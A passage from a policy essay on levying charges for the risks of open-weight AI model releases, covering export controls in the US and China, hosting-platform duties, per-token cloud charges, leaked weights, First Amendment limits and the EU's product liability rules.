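A regulator who counts foreign models when estimating marginal risk avoids this mistake. At 90% switching, the domestic release adds only $2 million of harm and $1 million of benefits, so its releaser owes the $1 million difference, pays it and publishes. But an accurate charge falls almost entirely on the releasers of the leading open models, most of whom the regulator can't reach. American and European releasers would owe very little, except where they lead, perhaps among small models that run on a laptop.

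Just Security similarly argues that export controls are unlikely to succeed once open releases and fine-tuning communities have spread innovation around the world. A charge is milder than a prohibition, but it is also hard to enforce when development is spread across many countries.

### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

After Moonshot announced K3 in July, a White House official accused the company of distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the options included sanctions and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) expected both governments to act and the steady flow of highly capable open models to end soon. By mid-October Washington had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the list over distillation, according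 to Zhou Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026).

Sanctions would make the charge harder to collect. Americans generally may not do business with a sanctioned company, so if Moonshot were sanctioned, it could hardly hire an American agent to register its models and pay the charge. A ban would raise no money, because a state can charge only for releases it is prepared to allow.

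The American government also runs a voluntary safety review of new models, which apparently leaves out open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies. He opposes a general ban on open models but wants the review to cover them and would block those that fail. The review would be the obvious source of risk estimates for a regulator setting a charge. If it continued to exclude open-weight models, the regulator would need its own testing programme, though CAISI's work on K3 shows that the government has people who could run one.

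Congress has concentrated on what the government itself buys. A House bill introduced on 1 October would stop federal agencies from using models developed by "foreign entities of concern", or software built on them. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would keep models from Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies out of the Department of Defense, along with models substantially derived from them by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. This definition of a derivative is wider than SB 1047's, which left out distilled models. The House bill and the Senate draft were both still proposals in October.

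If either bill passed, contractors would have to find out which models their software rests on, and a charge on releasers would need the same records. Purchasing rules are also harder to avoid than such a charge, because the buyer is in the country. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a third bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Its supporters want more American releases, which a levy on American releasers would discourage.

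China proposed its own controls on 16 October. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would cover 23 AI technologies and would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when foreigners use one through a website, app or programming interface. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports a threshold of 2 trillion parameters, which K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed. But models that are already open would be exempt, and future open releases would get automatic licences.

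Companies must register before they export a listed technology. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) cites a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, which reported that the two companies had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. The account also described a ban on exporting models trained on what China classes as "core data", which might hold back some releases.

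On these terms most Chinese open models would still be released, so leakage would continue. Through registration, Beijing learns who is about to publish what, and that is the ideal time to collect a charge. But only Beijing could collect it then, and much of the harm would fall on other countries. In July Xi Jinping presented China as a provider of AI for the whole world, which doesn't suggest much interest in taxing open releases.

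MacCarthy thinks cooperation with China is the way to deal with dangerous models outside American jurisdiction, and the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September. If both countries charged their own releasers at similar rates, most of the leakage would stop. Neither government is known to have proposed this.

### Billing the releaser or its representative

A government can control access to a closed model through the company that runs it. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its two strongest models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Moonshot could not switch off its open-weight model K3 for everybody, even if every government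 asked.

A tax bill sent to Beijing is also hard to enforce. Courts in the United States and Britain traditionally refuse to collect other countries' taxes, and there is no reason to expect Chinese courts to do otherwise. The charging country can only threaten to cut off something the releaser wants, usually access to its customers there. If Moonshot expected to earn $50 million from European customers over two years, it would pay a $20 million levy to keep them. A university, or a laboratory with few paying customers abroad, would ignore the bill.

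Blocking Moonshot's paid service for not paying the charge would also be counterproductive, because it would push customers towards copies of the free weights. Moonshot can monitor the people who use its own service and ban those who misuse it, but it can't monitor use of the copies.

Germany requires foreign electronics sellers to appoint a representative in the country who takes on the producer's duties. The EU's AI Act has a weaker rule, under which a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there before putting a general-purpose model on the market. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The representative keeps documents and answers the regulator's questions but doesn't pay for harm. A representative who owed a $20 million levy would demand the money from the releaser in advance, so the state would still depend on the releaser's willingness to comply.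 Electronics sellers comply largely because online marketplaces make it hard to sell much otherwise.

### Hosting platforms and the marketplace precedent

Many small foreign sellers used to reach European customers through sites such as Amazon without paying for the disposal of what they sold. An OECD paper estimated that such sellers accounted for roughly 5 to 10% of the electronics market. Countries responded by placing duties on the marketplaces. Since July 2022, marketplaces in Germany may not list packaged goods from sellers who are not on the packaging register, and since July 2023 they must also check electronics sellers against the stiftung ear register. France has gone further since 2022 by requiring marketplaces to take on a seller's obligations themselves unless the seller proves that it has met them.

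The number of companies in the German packaging register rose steeply after the checks began, partly because Germany extended the duty to register to many more companies on the same day. Registered sellers may also still report less packaging than they sold. Even so, thousands of small sellers whom German officials could not have pursued in China now have a strong reason to register.

For open weights, the marketplace would be Hugging Face, which is an American company. Before listing a new model, it would ask for a number showing that the releaser had registered and paid. Only a few of the 3 million models on the site would need one, but the host would have to know which. File size is easy to check and would identify the flagships, since K3 takes up well over a terabyte even when compressed, but it is little help in identifying small models distilled from a flagship. To find models listed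 under new names without the charge being paid, the host would need tools that trace a model's lineage, and these produce false alarms.

A marketplace earns a commission on each sale, so it gains from keeping a seller who complies, but Hugging Face earns little or nothing from most free downloads. If it owed $20 million for each mistake, as a French-style rule would imply, it would refuse any model it had doubts about, including harmless ones from universities that had not filled in the form.

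Downloaders can also go elsewhere more easily than shoppers can. Alibaba runs its own hosting site, ModelScope, from which anyone could download a model that Hugging Face had refused. MacCarthy replies that a ban could reach Hugging Face and the American cloud companies, and that dangerous models would become as unattractive to ordinary companies as other things sold on the dark web. This argument is persuasive about ordinary companies, because a releaser that wants American business customers would register for the same reason that a fridge maker does. It is much weaker about criminals, who already use the dark web.

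### A charge on companies that run the models

Cloud companies that run open models for paying customers are the easiest to charge, because they are within the state's jurisdiction, keep accounts and can add the charge to their prices. Suppose the risk from a model's derivatives is valued at $20 million, and cloud companies in the charging country will process 500 trillion tokens with the model. A charge of 4 cents per million tokens would cover the full amount, without the state having to find a foreign releaser such as Moonshot or get its cooperation.

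A charge on hosting would cover much of the use of foreign models. The largest ones need far more memory than any laptop has, so most businesses pay someone else to run them. Microsoft told reporters in June that it was considering using a version of DeepSeek V4, fine-tuned and hosted on its own cloud, in one of its workplace products. A hosting charge also avoids the leakage problem of a release levy, since the same rate would apply to American and Chinese models of equal risk.

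It can influence foreign releasers a little. If the rate depended on measured risk, cloud companies would pay less to run the version of K3.1 Pro without the hacking material, and a releaser that wants many users would take that into account. The effect would be small at 4 cents.

But a hosting charge falls on the use that does the least harm. A cloud company can watch for misuse and ban customers, as a closed developer does, so a fraudster who worries about getting caught runs the model privately and avoids the charge. Self-hosting is also becoming easier. According to Ferrari, laptops that went on sale this autumn can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters, which are mostly smaller versions of the flagship models. A customer can also rent bare machines and load the weights itself, and then the cloud company may not know which model is running.

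Private use can also do good. When Hugging Face analysed the break-in by OpenAI's models, it ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, partly to keep sensitive data inside the company. Hugging Face would have paid nothing, and neither would a criminal with the same equipment. Companies that rent their models would pay for both.

Cloud companies in countries without the charge would also escape it, though customers who care about speed or data protection may not want to use them. A hosting charge works better for funding the common defences that a producer responsibility fund would pay for, such as security patches and DNA screening, than as a corrective charge, because most of the harm happens elsewhere and the payer doesn't face it.

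### Leaks, old weights and companies that close

In January 2024 a pseudonymous account uploaded a strong language model called miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it, and that Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2. If the releaser is whoever first publishes the weights, the employee was miqu's releaser and presumably could not have paid a levy. Charging Mistral instead would have penalized it for trusting a customer. A registration check would probably have kept the file off Hugging Face, but the employee could still have posted it elsewhere.

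Peer-to-peer networks, in which users copy files directly from each other's computers, have no host to check uploads. When Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, somebody posted the weights on such a network within about a week. Mistral has deliberately published models this way. A charge on hosting would still apply when a cloud company ran these models for customers, so some use of a model would be charged even if its release was not.

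Applying the charge to weights published before it began raises a question of fairness as well as collection. China's draft controls exempt such weights, and the EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar backdated duty on solar panels. A release levy would therefore have to exempt K3, and old models would remain available to anyone who didn't want a newer one. A charge on running models avoids this objection because it applies to this year's service, not to a past release.

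If a releaser dissolves after publishing, the state loses any money still due, such as instalments, annual fees or a supplementary charge. A company could exploit this by setting up a subsidiary with no money, publishing through it and closing it a month later, much as some Texas operators sold their equipment and left their wells behind. The law should require full payment or a guarantee before publication, or make the parent company responsible for what is owed.

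### Whether the charge would burden speech

The US First Amendment limits laws that restrict speech, and American courts have applied it to computer code. In the 1990s the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, publish an encryption program without a licence. A federal appeals court ruled for him because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas. The court later withdrew that opinion for a rehearing and the department settled, but other courts adopted the opinion's reasoning. In a 2001 case about a program that unlocked DVDs, an appeals court agreed that code could be speech but upheld an order against distributing the program, because the order targeted what the program did.

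Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code because they are billions of numbers that even an expert can't read, and people use them to make a machine do something. He borrows the law professor Orin Kerr's example that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make a padlock speech. He allows for exceptions, such as a person who publishes weights as a protest against AI regulation, or a restriction that keeps people from using models at all. He thinks the government would still win the protest case if its interest was important and unrelated to suppressing speech, and if it restricted no more than necessary. A charge should pass that test more easily than a ban, because publication remains legal.

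*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) reads the First Amendment more broadly, arguing that it protects what AI systems produce because Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source. Barthold adds that it protects a company's choices about training data and guardrails, as it protects an editor's choices. On that view, even a rebate for filtering the training data is suspect, since the state would be paying companies to make particular editorial choices. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends building protections into any licensing system.

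If courts treated weights as speech, two Supreme Court cases would make a levy harder to defend. In 1983 the court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, partly because an exemption for the first $100,000 left only a few large papers paying. A levy that exempts universities and low-risk models would also fall on a few large publishers. In 1992 the court struck down a county's fee for parades and demonstrations that officials could raise if they expected a hostile crowd to need more policing. A levy on derivative risk similarly charges a publisher for what other people are likely to do. A fixed formula based on what a model can do, such as breaking into computers, would be legally safer than one that gives officials discretion or singles out particular subjects.

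Moonshot probably couldn't bring such a case, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights. Its American users and hosts could sue instead, relying on their own right to receive information. Section 230, the American law that shields websites from most liability for what users post, is another obstacle for a state that wants to make Hugging Face pay for its uploaders, though Congress could write an exception.

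### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries, property damage and loss of personal data caused by defective products, even without proof that they were careless, and it expressly treats software as a product. It doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, so it falls under the 1985 rules, which didn't make clear whether software counted as a product.

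The exception covers only non-commercial supply, and under the directive a business that gives software away in the course of its trade is still supplying it commercially. A student who uploads a fine-tuned model for fun is almost certainly exempt. Moonshot gives weights away partly to win paying customers, so a court might well call that commercial. Courts will also have to decide whether open weights without the training data count as open-source software. A company that builds an exempt model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects.

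Most of the harm used to justify a charge falls outside the directive. Purely financial loss doesn't count, so the victim of a fraudulent email gets nothing. Companies can't claim, which leaves out a small business whose network an attacker has taken over. The victim also has to identify the product and show that it was defective, and a model that writes a persuasive email on request may be working as designed.

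The directive covers claims by victims, not taxes, so it leaves member states free to charge releasers. It bars them from making product liability stricter than the EU's version, so a national law could not remove the open-source exception. A levy on hobbyists would be awkward when the directive has just excused them from liability, and most legislatures would probably apply the same exception to the levy.

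For products from outside the EU, the directive lets victims claim against companies besides the manufacturer, first the importer or the manufacturer's representative, then a company that stores and ships the product, and in some cases the distributor or the online marketplace. A file that people download directly from a foreign site may have none of these. If there is nobody to hold liable, or if the liable company is insolvent or has closed, member states may compensate victims through a national scheme, preferably one that doesn't use public money. A fund that releasers and hosting companies paid into would be one such scheme.
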